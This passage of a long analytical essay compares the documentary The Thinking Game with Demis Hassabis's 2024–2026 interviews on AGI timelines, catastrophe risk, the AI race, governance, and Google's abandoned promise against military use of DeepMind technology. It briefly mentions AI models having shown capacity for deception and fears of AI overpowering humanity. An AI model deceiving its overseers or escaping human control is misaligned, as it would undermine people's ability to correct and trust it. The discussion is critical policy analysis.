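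The film itself points to two difficulties with this reasoning. First, if AlphaGo did start a space race in AI, DeepMind helped make AGI harder to avoid, and it can't treat the competition as something it had no part in. In the closing minutes, a speaker compares the pace of AI to a boulder gathering speed down a hill and, according to Deciphr, says that "we" kicked it off. That is a fair admission, but it is an odd reason to trust the people responsible.

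The second difficulty is that governments able to agree on safety rules for AGI and enforce them might also be able to agree to delay it. One could argue that countries could agree on standards but not on a pause, because standards would require each country to give up less, but no one in the film makes that argument.

After the film's account of AlphaFold, the speakers talk more warmly about the future. They say that AI will be humanity's most important invention, that AGI is on the horizon, and that the next generation will live in a radically different world. They also say that every moment counts and that people must be responsible stewards of the technology. They no longer mention the dozen breakthroughs that Hassabis thought necessary, or most of the specific dangers. Instead, they speak of a duty that falls chiefly on those building AGI.

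### Would an advertisement have included this?

Critics differ over how much weight the film gives the warnings. Next Best Picture complained that AI's detractors get only an "extremely select few backhanded snippets of airtime", while DeepMind's people reply with metaphors. The Reviews Hub called it "ultimately a celebratory film" with "muted warnings". Mansel Stimpson of Film Review Daily thought the scenes about abuse raise an alarming question that the film isn't trying to debate, and he found the film an honest account that never becomes propaganda. A viewer, Karthik Chidambaram, wrote that the film "doesn't look away from the risks".

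Stimpson's case is stronger than the film's origins may suggest. The Film Collaborative's synopsis describes breakthroughs, setbacks and scientific adventure but doesn't mention danger, and neither does the description of the free version on YouTube. The film includes missiles and Hawking, which a viewer wouldn't expect from the publicity alone. Kohs also kept a good deal of failure in the film. Chen noted that several members of the AlphaFold team had considered the project a fool's errand. Few companies would choose to tell a large audience that, though the figure of 300 million viewers is uncertain.

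Fear can also be good for business, however. A company that compares its product with fire or the atomic bomb warns people about it but also tells them it is enormously powerful, and investors and ambitious young scientists may hear the second message more clearly. Failure can help too, if the story ends in success, because it makes the success more impressive. A very good advertisement could therefore have included both the Oppenheimer comparison and the fool's errand.

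The remark about humanlike AI is harder to explain that way. It criticises a design choice that helps sell chatbots and assistants, and Kohs opens the film with a user talking to such an assistant. The worries about disinformation and lost jobs wouldn't impress customers either. Google either didn't mind these lines or didn't stop Kohs from including them, and both possibilities count in the film's favour.

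## Do Hassabis's outside interviews match The Thinking Game?

Hassabis's outside interviews mostly match *The Thinking Game* on AGI, with one large exception. By 2026 he was telling interviewers that competition made it hard for any laboratory to be careful, a connection the film barely makes.

Kohs first showed the film in June 2024, so interviews from before then can reveal something he might have included. Most people watched it from November 2025 onwards, and interviews from around that time show whether it still reflected Hassabis's views. These later interviews can't show that Kohs left anything out, because he couldn't film opinions Hassabis didn't yet hold.

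Three conversations from 2026 are especially useful because they are long and Hassabis didn't choose the questions. In January, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, questioned him and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The Forum published a transcript. *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, by the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, prints a podcast interview from the same meeting. Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, later interviewed Hassabis in front of students, and McDowell (2026) published the transcript in June.

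### When might AGI arrive?

The film includes several remarks about when AGI will come, but nobody in its long discussion gives a year. Near the start, among news reports about the 2023 safety summit, someone who is probably Hassabis says that AGI is "pretty close, I think". More than fifty minutes later, Hassabis guesses that it will take about a dozen more big breakthroughs and hopes to see it in his lifetime. This more cautious remark is probably about four years older than the first. He makes it around the time of a visit to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the person introducing him mentions that the Royal Society elected him a fellow the year before. That election was in 2018. Kohs doesn't date either remark, so a real change of mind looks like ordinary uncertainty.

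Dated outside interviews show Hassabis's estimate of the time until AGI getting shorter. In February 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI-like systems within a decade. He said nearly the same on DeepMind's own podcast later that year, according to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, a listener's notes on an internet forum. In 2025 he began to attach probabilities to his forecasts. Wilkins (2025) mocked one of these forecasts in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us “Colonize the Galaxy”*. It came from an interview with Wired in which Hassabis also said he expected an era of "maximum human flourishing" to begin in 2030.

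| Date | Setting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 2019 | Visit to Princeton, shown in the film | About a dozen breakthroughs away; he hopes within his lifetime |
| February 2024 | Podcast interview | Would not surprise him within a decade |
| 2025 | On stage in Paris | 50 per cent by the end of the decade |
| June 2025 | Magazine interview | 50 per cent within five to ten years |
| January 2026 | Two interviews in Davos | Five to ten years; perhaps one or two breakthroughs |
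| June 2026 (published) | Stanford | About 2030, give or take a year |
| August 2026 | Announcement that he was stepping down | "Close at hand" |

These forecasts are less precise than they look. A 50 per cent chance "within five to ten years" has two deadlines, and the chance of meeting the later one must be higher. In Davos, Hassabis told Minton Beddoes that his timeline had not changed, which meant a 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade. Later in the conversation he said AGI was five to ten years away, which would be 2031 at the earliest. He was probably speaking loosely, but anyone quoting him can choose either date.

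The drop from a dozen breakthroughs to one or two mainly reflects a change in Hassabis's view over time. He told Levin that the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, had learned language from the internet without having to act in the world. He had not expected that when he made the estimate in the film. Anyone who learned the figure of a dozen by watching *The Thinking Game* at Christmas 2025 therefore had an estimate about six years out of date, though that was not Kohs's fault.

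The interviewers also got explanations that the film lacks. Minton Beddoes read Hassabis his own forecast and asked if he stood by it. He did, and explained why he expected AGI later than Amodei, who thought it might be a year or two away. Computers can quickly check whether code runs or a proof is correct, so AI can improve fast at both. Checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment, which takes longer. He also thought that coming up with a good scientific question was much harder than answering one, and that current systems might lack one or two ingredients for it.

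Sam Altman had suggested to Kantrowitz that the industry had more or less passed AGI and should talk about superintelligence instead. When Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis, Hassabis disagreed sharply and said that nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". He defined AGI as a system with every cognitive ability that humans have, including the ability to invent a theory like Einstein's or a new kind of art, as Picasso did. He then added physical skill, such as an athlete's control of the body. In the film, a speaker defines full AGI as doing any cognitive task a person can do, which doesn't obviously include sport. Hassabis's target was harder, so his forecast of a few years was bolder than a viewer of the film would realise.

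### How likely is catastrophe?

Nobody in the film's discussion of AGI gives a probability of disaster. The closest anyone comes is a speaker who says that the subject is serious and worries them. Another says that people often ask what happens if AGI is far away, but that the real worry is that it will come faster than anyone can prepare for.

Hassabis also avoided putting a number on the chance of catastrophe outside the film. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for one in July 2025, Hassabis said it would suggest more precision than anyone had, though he thought the chance was definitely not zero and probably not negligible. That is still more than the film offers. A listener can dispute "not negligible", or ask why a company would keep building something with a non-negligible chance of ending in catastrophe, but it's hard to do either when a speaker only expresses worry.

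Hassabis had made a stronger public statement in May 2023, while Kohs was still filming. He signed a one-sentence statement, published by the American charity Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shane Legg and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it. The film's discussion of AGI doesn't mention the statement, which changes what viewers can conclude about Hassabis. They do hear a similar warning, that machines might overpower humanity, but probably from Stuart Russell and Stephen Hawking.

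In Davos, Minton Beddoes raised the possibility of an all-powerful, hostile AI with Amodei and pointed out that models had shown they were capable of deception. She then asked Hassabis a broader question, whether the past year had made him more hopeful or more worried, and he did not discuss deception. He said that he had thought about the risks since DeepMind began, that bad actors could repurpose AI for harm, and that making AI technically safe was "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". Without that time and space, he said, separate projects would race each other and safety would be much harder to ensure.

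Hassabis's reassurance holds only if people have time to make AI safe, and his later remarks mean that they currently don't. He told Levin that the competition was the fiercest the technology industry had ever seen and that progress was running ahead of scientists' understanding. Someone who believed this would have good reason to be alarmed, but Hassabis called himself a cautious optimist and said that humanity had always found an answer under pressure. That is a weak argument, because if humanity had ever failed to answer an extinction-level threat, nobody would be alive today.

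Hassabis gave a better argument when an audience member in Davos asked about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. One proposed answer is that civilisations destroy themselves with their own technology. Hassabis replied that if AI had destroyed them, the AI should still be out there, and astronomers should see it spreading or see its enormous structures, but they see neither. He guessed that the hard step was much earlier, when single cells evolved into more complex life. This counts against the idea that AI routinely destroys its makers and then expands across space. It doesn't cover an AI that destroys its makers and then stops working, and it is little help in estimating one planet's chances over the next ten years. Hassabis didn't claim otherwise, and said that humanity would have to write what happens next.

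Hassabis was blunter about the cause of the danger in Wired's *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), where he worried that developers might build the first AI systems unsafely or give them the wrong values. In the film, his identifiable warnings are mostly about how people might misuse AI that works properly.

### Can a laboratory be careful and still compete?

*The Thinking Game* presents caution as a matter of character. During the *StarCraft* match, a speaker says scientists with a powerful new technology should first try to understand it in controlled conditions. Much later, a speaker says it feels like a race to AGI. Nobody in the film asks how a laboratory can take the time for such careful study if it is in a race.

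Levin did ask Hassabis whether he still thought laboratories could regulate themselves. He pointed out that Hassabis had long said they should sometimes hold back dangerous technology, and that they were now competing at great speed.

Hassabis said he would have preferred researchers to build AGI in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. The best minds would have criticised one another's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime people could have benefited from specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, built by the same researchers. Instead, chatbots made general AI a valuable product, and companies found that they could improve it with money and engineering.

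He described the result as two races at once, one between companies, for whom it was "pretty life or death", and one between the United States and China. He called it a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better for itself by acting selfishly, though both would be better off cooperating. If two laboratories have equally good models and only one spends six months making its model safer, that laboratory loses customers to the other. Each therefore gains by rushing, whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that neither rushed. Good character doesn't solve this problem, because a careful laboratory may lose to a careless one.

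That is the largest difference between the film and the interviews. Part of it is a change over time, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about four years after Kohs began filming. But Hassabis had already warned at Asilomar in January 2017 that a race to the finish could lead people to cut corners on safety. He held the same basic view before Kohs began work on *The Thinking Game*, so the film could have included it. It isn't known whether he ever said it to Kohs on camera.

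The comparison with CERN also differs from the film's account of DeepMind's early days, in which someone who is probably Hassabis describes the first recruits as a "Manhattan Project, if you like," assembled to solve AI. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime race, while governments set up CERN to share research openly. Hassabis says in the film that he dreamed of creating useful technologies on the way to AGI, which is half of the Stanford plan, but the film leaves out the other half, in which AGI itself comes later.

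His attitude to delay differs even more. In the film he says that he sold DeepMind to Google because there was no time to waste. At Stanford he said that, if he could wave a magic wand, he would have accepted a wait of perhaps ten years. He may have changed his mind as AGI came closer and he began to worry less about never finishing than about finishing too soon. But the wait was also hypothetical, so accepting it did not require Google to give anything up.

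Minton Beddoes came closest to asking for concrete action. Hassabis told her that it might be good to go slightly slower so that society could get this right, but that this would take some coordination. Amodei said he would prefer that too, and asked why they couldn't slow down. "Well, you could just slow down," she said. Amodei answered that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, and was confident that he and Hassabis could then work something out. At the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer, and Hassabis agreed that this would be better for the world. She told the two men that they could do something about it, then closed the session.

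The subject deserved another five minutes, because Hassabis had made slowing down conditional on others doing the same but hadn't said whether any discovery about his own models would make Google stop alone. He had also told the same audience that Google DeepMind had brought back the intensity of a start-up and was getting used to "shipping our models more and more quickly". He may sincerely have wanted AI development to slow down while he was speeding up his own laboratory. The prisoners' dilemma explains how both could be true, but every company in the race can use it as an excuse.

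Kantrowitz asked more about the business, and Hassabis talked readily about smart glasses, coding tools and the Gemini chatbot, while in the film he recalls how tedious he found investors who asked what DeepMind's product was. In Davos, he said his job was to make sure Google DeepMind would win whether or not the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. He also showed more of his competitive side than he does in most of the film. When Kantrowitz said that *The Thinking Game* had made him feel sorry for DeepMind's opponents, Lee Sedol and the *StarCraft* player known as MaNa, Hassabis joked that he had thought Kantrowitz meant rival AI companies, and that he didn't feel sad about those.

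### Is AGI coming whatever anyone does?

In the film, an unidentified speaker, probably from DeepMind, says that AGI is coming whether or not the laboratory builds it. Hassabis said much the same at Stanford, where he told students not to wish AI away, because the genie wasn't going back in the bottle. But he also told them that the future was still to be written and not to listen to anyone who said otherwise.

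These statements are about different things, since Hassabis treats the arrival of AGI as close to certain but its effects as undecided. Amodei drew the same distinction in Davos, saying that the technology has been inevitable since people began working with fire, but that how people handle it is not. The speaker in the film also wants institutions to influence the outcome, so the film and the interviews agree on this point.

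Both leave the timing unclear, though, which is what people could most plausibly change. If a shared laboratory would have produced AGI ten years later, its arrival around 2030 would be a result of choices by companies and governments. Hassabis told Levin as much when he said chatbots had changed the dynamic. "AGI is coming" can mean that someone will build it eventually, or that someone will build it in about four years regardless of what anyone does. Hassabis gave good reasons for the first claim, but his account of events contradicts the second. The film's speaker doesn't separate the two, so a viewer could easily mistake support for the first as support for the second.

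A student at Stanford asked Hassabis what AI should never touch. He recommended building the first AGI systems purely as tools. Scientists and philosophers could then use them to define consciousness rigorously, and society could decide whether to cross a "second Rubicon" by making machines that at least seem conscious. He said society might decide against it. He thought intelligence and consciousness could exist separately.

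So Hassabis thought humanity could choose not to build seemingly conscious machines. But the pressures he blamed for the rush to AGI would apply to them too. People might well pay for a companion that appears to have feelings, and a company that refused to make one could lose customers to one that was willing to. If society can hold back from building these machines, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also delay AGI. One possible answer is that AGI is so useful that no country would give it up, while few people would miss a conscious chatbot. Hassabis didn't say this, and Levin moved on to ask what students should study.

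### Who should govern it?

The film's speakers call for institutions and global coordination but don't say who should run them.

Hassabis added little in February 2025. He said that governance had to be international, since otherwise nations would compete, and that governments, companies, academics and civil society should all take part. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) noted that he had no specific plan for this. In Davos eleven months later, he named one part of such a plan, international minimum safety standards that a system would have to meet before deployment.

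He went further at Stanford. He wanted governments to get involved urgently, but thought ordinary regulation was too slow for a field in which two-year-old rules would be long out of date. He asked for light rules that regulators could quickly adapt to new risks, probably with information from the leading laboratories, because they saw the newest systems first. He also admitted that leading scientists wouldn't agree on even a short list of the checks AI needs. He said he had some ideas and would probably talk about them later in the year.

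This is more concrete than anything in the film, though still some way from a proposal. It also raises two difficulties that Levin didn't have time to pursue. First, rules that are both global and quick to adapt would be unusual, because many governments must consent to each change in an international agreement. A treaty could set up a permanent body and let it update the technical standards itself, but governments would then have to trust that body with a great deal of power. Second, regulators need the laboratories' knowledge, but Google would be advising on rules for its own products and its competitors'. Hassabis didn't say who would check that advice.

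The listener who took notes on DeepMind's podcast thought governments needn't wait for scientists to agree, and was disappointed by what they saw as a policy of waiting and assessing. They argued that governments could already license the largest training runs, prepare ways to pause them, and make laboratories disclose dangerous capabilities. Each measure would restrict Google even if its rivals abroad had agreed to nothing. The measures are mainly meant to find out what the risks are and make it possible to stop, and those needs change more slowly than the models do. This would help answer an objection Hassabis might reasonably raise, that rules written too early would target the wrong risks.

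### Conviction or rehearsal?

Hassabis repeats some phrases almost word for word in different settings. In the film, he wants to use AI as "the ultimate tool" for solving scientific problems. He also used the phrase with Minton Beddoes and Levin, and in a video interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, which the transcription service Cockatoo published. It is also in the title of his conversation with James Manyika. The film's criticism of moving fast and breaking things resembles what he told TIME for a profile in January 2023. In Davos and at Stanford, he called himself a big believer in human ingenuity and said it was "incumbent on" the industry to demonstrate more benefits like AlphaFold's.

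Hassabis may repeat himself because he settled these questions long ago and says what he thinks. Or he may have found wording that works, perhaps with Google's press officers, and learned it. The repetition doesn't show which explanation is right, because either would produce it. Both could also be true, since many people rehearse things they believe.

The film also influenced some of the interviews, so their agreement with it counts for a little less. Levin opened by mentioning a recent film and book about Hassabis. Kantrowitz was free to ask whatever he liked, but Google's film prompted one of his questions. He had watched *The Thinking Game* and thought the phone assistant in it obviously belonged in smart glasses. Hassabis agreed, named the companies making them with Google, and said they might start to appear by the summer.

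Hassabis himself offered a better test than repetition. When Kantrowitz mentioned that OpenAI might put advertisements in its chatbot, Hassabis wondered why anyone who expected AGI soon would bother, and said that "actions speak louder than words". The same test applies to Google. If Google held back a profitable model for safety reasons while its competitors went ahead, that would be strong evidence that the caution was real. If it slowed down only when they did, or when a model wasn't ready, his preference for a slower pace would look more like something companies say. Giving away AlphaFold's predictions is evidence that he cares about science, since he told Levin that they could have been hugely valuable to keep. But it doesn't show how he would act on AGI, because sharing them didn't put DeepMind behind in that race.

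His early statements suggest that he sincerely believes in the goal and the dangers. He was warning of a race in 2017, when he thought AGI was decades away and Google had no chatbot to defend. He has also changed his forecasts as the technology changed, and explained why. His remark at a Google event that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" is weaker evidence. Levin guessed that it hadn't thrilled Google's press team, and Hassabis said that society needed to hear it because there wasn't long to prepare. But he was also telling Google's audience that the company was building the most important technology in history.

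Hassabis's proposed remedy, coordination, is the part that most resembles a company message. It is a sensible answer to a prisoners' dilemma, and he probably believes in it, but it is also the one form of caution that requires nothing of Google until everyone else has agreed. His move out of the chief executive's job in August 2026 may help show whether his beliefs or his position at the company better explain his support for it. If daily responsibility for products had been holding him back, he should now be readier to say what Google ought to do on its own. This is an imperfect test because he is still chief scientist of the parent company.

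Kohs filmed Hassabis for years, often late at night, and the unused footage may be the best evidence about that period. Dated recordings would show when Hassabis began to talk about extinction, or about a race that put careful developers at a disadvantage, and whether he used the same sentences late at night as he did on stage.

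## What became of the promise on military use and surveillance?

About 36 minutes into *The Thinking Game*, an interviewer reminds Hassabis that when Google bought DeepMind, he got it to promise that "technology you developed won't be used by the military for surveillance". Hassabis agrees, and the interviewer says, "Tell us about that." He answers that technology is neutral, and adds that he personally thinks autonomous weaponry is "just a very bad idea". The exchange takes about 25 seconds on screen before the conversation moves on.

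The film's one definite safeguard is therefore stated by an interviewer the subtitles don't name, and Hassabis only confirms it. Viewers don't learn whether Google put the promise in writing, how long it would last or who could enforce it. Kohs may have cut a fuller answer. The word "us" suggests that the clip comes from a broadcast or a public event, not from one of Kohs's own interviews, and the dialogue gives no date.

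Kohs intercuts the exchange with the *StarCraft* match, just after speakers worry about military AI and surveillance. Within half a minute, another speaker compares Hassabis to Oppenheimer and describes both as "unleashing a new force upon humanity". The promise is one of the few comforting things in these minutes, because it suggests that someone saw the danger years ago and got Google to agree to a limit.

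### The terms of the 2014 sale

The sale agreement is not public, so outsiders know its terms on military use and surveillance only from descriptions. According to The Verge, Hassabis told Wired in 2015 that the terms kept DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance applications. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in 2026, quotes Hassabis as saying that no technology from DeepMind would be used for "military or intelligence purposes".

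The accounts differ on whether the second ban covered surveillance or intelligence, but they agree that the first covered all military use. The interviewer in the film may have meant the same two bans and run them together. Taken literally, though, the interviewer's words describe a much weaker promise, which would stop an army from spying with DeepMind's technology but not from choosing targets with it.

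### From all military work to weapons

Google adopted company-wide AI rules in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition, and Google let its contract expire, according to The Next Web. The AI Principles, issued that June, ruled out AI for weapons mainly intended to injure people and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and recruitment, according to Slashdot's *Google Promises Its AI Will Not Be Used For Weapons*, which cited a New York Times report.

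The Principles applied to all of Google's AI, but they forbade much less than the 2014 promise, which had covered only DeepMind's. For example, letting an army use a DeepMind model to plan its food supplies would break the promise but not the Principles. In 2018 Hassabis also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

By 2024 the difference between the promise and the Principles mattered in practice. TIME reported that Google's cloud business was selling software that included DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, among them Israel's defence ministry. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed a protest letter dated 16 May 2024. They asked their leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind's technology,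 and to set up a body to prevent military use in future. They named no country and wrote that the letter was not about any particular conflict.

Google replied that its contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory said this was "so specifically unspecific" that nobody could tell what it meant. In June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told a staff meeting that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. This repeated the 2018 promise, which still allowed plenty of other military work. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the three requests, according to TIME's sources.

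*The Thinking Game* premiered during this dispute. According to a photo caption in Fortune, Hassabis attended the screening on 7 June 2024, three weeks after the date on the letter. The festival version was almost the same length as the later streaming version, so it probably included the exchange about the promise. If so, its first audience heard a true statement about what Google had agreed to ten years earlier. They did not learn from it that some DeepMind employees believed the company's technology was already reaching armies.

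### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis announced the new version in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post he wrote with James Manyika, the Google executive who later interviewed him for *Daedalus*. They wrote that they were updating the Principles to focus on three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They didn't mention that the old version had banned anything.

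In its new rules, Google promised to keep to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh" its risks. Google had used that test since 2018, but the old rules also banned AI for weapons designed to injure people, regardless of the benefits. Without that ban, managers could approve such a project if they judged that its benefits were large enough.

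*Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025), a newspaper column carried by TechCentral, accused Hassabis of presenting the change as inevitable progress. In Business Standard, which ran the same column, the columnist was troubled that "Hassabis, of all people" had put his name to the justification. The columnist feared that automated weapons would respond to one another at machine speed and leave "no time for diplomacy". Someone in *The Thinking Game* gives nearly the same warning, about wars too fast for people to comprehend, less than a minute before the interviewer mentions Google's promise.

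### How Hassabis explained it

Ten days after the post, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quoted him as saying, "We're the same people who we were yesterday." He said that Google's values had not changed but the world had, since many companies now offered capable models, some of them free, and "Western democratic values are under threat". He thought Google had a duty to help where it was unusually well qualified, such as defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

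In April 2025, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) reminded Hassabis of the 2014 contract and pointed out that Google now sold DeepMind's technology to the American and Israeli armed forces. Perrigo then asked whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI, a question the film's interviewer had not asked. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis said. He gave much the same reasons as before and added that working with governments helped Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He didn't dispute Perrigo's description of the contract or explain what had become of it.

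Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that Hassabis had announced the changes himself, and that the two statements can't both be true. Hassabis may have meant only the principle of weighing benefits against harm, which remained. But people rely on a ban because it rules out some uses whatever their benefits, so Turner is right on the point that mattered to the protesters.

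Events partly support the argument from availability. Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments, took over Project Maven after Google left it, so the protest changed who did the work but didn't stop it. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, named eight companies that would supply AI for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), so one more refusal would not have left it without a supplier. Still, many people decline to take part in things that will happen anyway, and Hassabis had signed a pledge to do that over autonomous weapons. Turner adds that when someone signs such a pledge and then stays at a company that sells unrestricted AI to the military, that person's next commitment is worth less. This is true even if another company would have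 supplied the AI.

The danger to democracies explains less of the change than Hassabis suggested. Google had expressly left room for military cybersecurity work in 2018, so it didn't need to remove the bans to help with cyber defence. Perhaps Google expected that customers would not separate tools for stopping attacks from tools for making them, but Hassabis didn't say so. It is harder still to see why defending democratic values required Google to drop its ban on surveillance violating international norms.

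### The Pentagon contract of 2026

A year later, the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that about 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to prevent a similar deal. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff, but the staff never gave Turner an answer.

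Google signed a contract with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that employees found out from news stories shared in group chats. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". The models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

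Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He added that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. A Google spokesperson repeated the company's view that AI shouldn't be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). The contract gives Google little means of holding the Pentagon to that view.

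The models in question are Google DeepMind's Gemini models. If the 2014 promise meant what Hassabis said it did, Google could not sign this contract without breaking it. A lawyer might argue that the promise doesn't cover Gemini, because Gemini came from the unit Google formed by merging its laboratories in 2023 and not from the company it bought. Nobody outside Google can test that argument without the text of the promise. Google has not announced an end to the promise, but it may have lapsed in one of DeepMind's reorganisations.

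In February 2026, however, Google withdrew from a Pentagon programme on drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records seen by Bloomberg showed an internal ethics review had come first. Hassabis had told Axios that he was comfortable with Google's committees and senior people, and they may have stopped Google's involvement in this case. He had also told his biographer that he gave up looking for safety guarantees that required no trust in Google, and settled for a seat "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. But because Google publicly attributes the withdrawal to resources, outsiders have no rule to hold it to next time.

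### What the staff did

More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai against the deal. A similar protest had ended Google's part in Maven in 2018, but Fortune (2026) reported that this time the leadership "dug in its heels". Current and former employees had earlier told Fortune that layoffs and heavy spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google had also dismissed more than two dozen people who protested against Project Nimbus in 2024.

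In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind's London laboratory backed a bid for union recognition, though DeepMind pointed out that its employees as a whole had not voted. The organisers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli armed forces. They also asked Google to restore the 2018 ban, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

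Turner resigned in June. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, resigned in October, saying that Google's oversight was too weak both for military AI and for developing superintelligence safely, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts consistently and follows its AI Principles. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on running electricity grids more efficiently, resigned the same month over the American and Israeli contracts. Her farewell letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), placed AI that cuts waste and protects ecosystems in "a fantasy world".

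On 12 November two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to order a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). At the start of December, Steinhorn expected about 1,200 London employees to vote soon (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

### The same scene on YouTube

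Most of the film's audience saw the exchange about the promise after Google had dropped the bans.

| Date | The commitment | The film |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google promises to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use | |
| June 2018 | AI Principles ban certain weapons and surveillance | Kohs starts filming that year |
| 16 May 2024 | DeepMind staff protest against military contracts | |
| 7 June 2024 | | Premiere in New York |
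| 4 February 2025 | Google drops the bans | |
| 7 February 2025 | | Paid streaming begins |
| 25 November 2025 | | Free release on YouTube |
| 27 April 2026 | Google signs the classified Pentagon contract | |

Paid streaming began three days after the revision, probably too late to alter the film, but Google had more than nine months to change it before the free release. The passage appears to have stayed in the YouTube version, as VideoHighlight's outline places Google's commitment between the warnings about surveillance and the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Neither the description under the video nor Google's announcement of the free release mentions the revision. Automatic outlines cover only speech, so they would miss an on-screen caption, but none of the published accounts of the film mentions one.

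Google did update its publicity to include AlphaFold's Nobel Prize, which came after the premiere and is mentioned in both the description and the notice. Whoever wrote them probably wanted to attract viewers and gave no thought to a 25-second exchange in the middle of the film. Even so, viewers learn about the prize but not the bad news about the promise.

The exchange is as accurate now as it was in 2024, because Google did make a promise when it bought DeepMind. But it misleads, because people normally assume a promise still holds unless told otherwise. WordSpike's automatic summary, dated six days after the free release, makes this mistake. It uses the present tense to describe "ethical pacts with Google" that prevent military misuse of AI, and recommends that other developers seek similar commitments.

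Google could have left Kohs's film unchanged and added a correction to the video's description, as newspapers do with old articles. Without one, the scene is decent evidence that Hassabis obtained a promise in 2014, but poor evidence of what Google has permitted since.

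## Which parts of DeepMind's history do the films leave out?

The largest omission from *The Thinking Game* is the argument over who would control DeepMind's technology, which lasted from the sale to Google in 2014 until at least 2021. The film also seems to leave out one of DeepMind's three founders, a legal case about hospital records, and the merger that made the lab responsible for Google's main AI models.

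VideoHighlight and Deciphr separately produced automatic summaries of the film's dialogue, and both mention the sale but none of the other subjects. Those subjects probably have no scene of their own. The summaries can't prove that a subject is missing, though, because a summary can omit a name spoken in the film. A passing remark or a face in archive footage is still possible.

A director may leave something out because it doesn't fit the story, it happened outside the filming period, or the film's owner wouldn't welcome it. The filming period explains very few of the omissions in *The Thinking Game*, because Kohs filmed from 2018 to 2024 and covered the earlier years through interviews and old footage. It explains more of the omissions in *AlphaGo*, which premiered before the regulator ruled on the hospital case and six years before the merger. *AlphaGo* could have mentioned the dispute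 over control, but viewers had little need to know about it to follow five games of Go.

### The third founder

Mustafa Suleyman ran DeepMind's business side and its work on practical uses of AI. He was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother and often ate and slept at the family's house, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay based on Mallaby's biography and the documentary. The essay's author, who works at a Chinese AI laboratory, calls its contents mostly gossip. According to a tianpan.co review of the biography (2026), Hassabis recruited Suleyman at a poker game.

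In VideoHighlight's outline of the founding, Legg introduces himself, he and Hassabis discuss how to build AGI, and "the duo" starts a company. One viewer's published notes also name only Hassabis and Legg as founders. In *AlphaGo*, the unnamed speaker who proposes a working group of AI companies could be Suleyman, since he became one of the first co-chairs of the group they formed.

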